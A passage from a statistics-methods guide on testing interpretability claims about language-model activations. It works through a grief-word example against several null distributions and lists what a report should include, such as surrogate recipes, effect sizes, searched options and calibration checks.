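|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | 2.4 | 0.001 | 640 |
| Covariance-matched directions | 1.6 | 0.001 | 58 |
| Other groups of related words | 1.1 | 0.012 | 57 |
| Same key words, no bereavement | 0.6 | 0.021 | 47 |
| Other bad news | 0.1 | 0.710 | 52 |

The difference of 2.4 means that the grief words are about 11 times as probable, relative to the control words, as they are for a random isotropic direction. The p-value against this null is 0.001, but it is not evidence of bereavement, because the same null also gives a significant result for 640 of the 1,000 sets in which nobody died. This is probably because *sorry* outscores *guitar* in most chats.

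The other four nulls are well calibrated. The messages about death differ from ordinary activations, and grief words score higher in them than other groups of related words do. But most of the effect disappears when the control message contains the same key words. The remaining difference of 0.6 makes the grief words about 1.8 times as probable.

The test detects no difference between bereavement and other bad news. To check how large a difference it can detect, the researcher adds a concept vector to the control messages at three strengths. The test detects a difference of 1.0 in 98% of runs, 0.6 in 66% and 0.3 in 24%. A large difference between bereavement and other bad news is therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a small one.

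The 0.6 is probably too high, since it comes from the best of six combinations. With the lens and layers now fixed, the researcher measures it again on 100 new pairs and gets 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.74.

The evidence supports a weaker form of the original claim. The model's activation at the full stop reflects more than the words *grandmother* and *died*, but this could equally be a representation of bad news or of bereavement.

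### What to report

A reader should be able to rebuild the null distribution and see how much the result depends on it. That takes six things:

- The recipe for the surrogates. "Random directions" isn't enough. The report should give their distribution and length, the text behind any covariance estimate, and the matching rules for word lists.

- The number of surrogates. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) used 100 random directions per comparison, so its p-values can't fall below 1/101. Effects as different as 0.302 and 0.761 both have p = 0.010.

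- The effect size against each null, along with that null's mean and spread. In the grief example, the fall from 2.4 to 0.6 is more informative than the change in p-value from 0.001 to 0.021.

- Everything the researcher searched, including lenses, layers, positions, word lists and prompts that didn't make it into the final result.

- The results of the calibration and power checks, including any null that failed.

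- The code, prompts and individual surrogate scores. The study with the displaced null had saved only the mean, minimum and maximum of each set of 512 shuffles, and had to run them all again to find their standard deviation.
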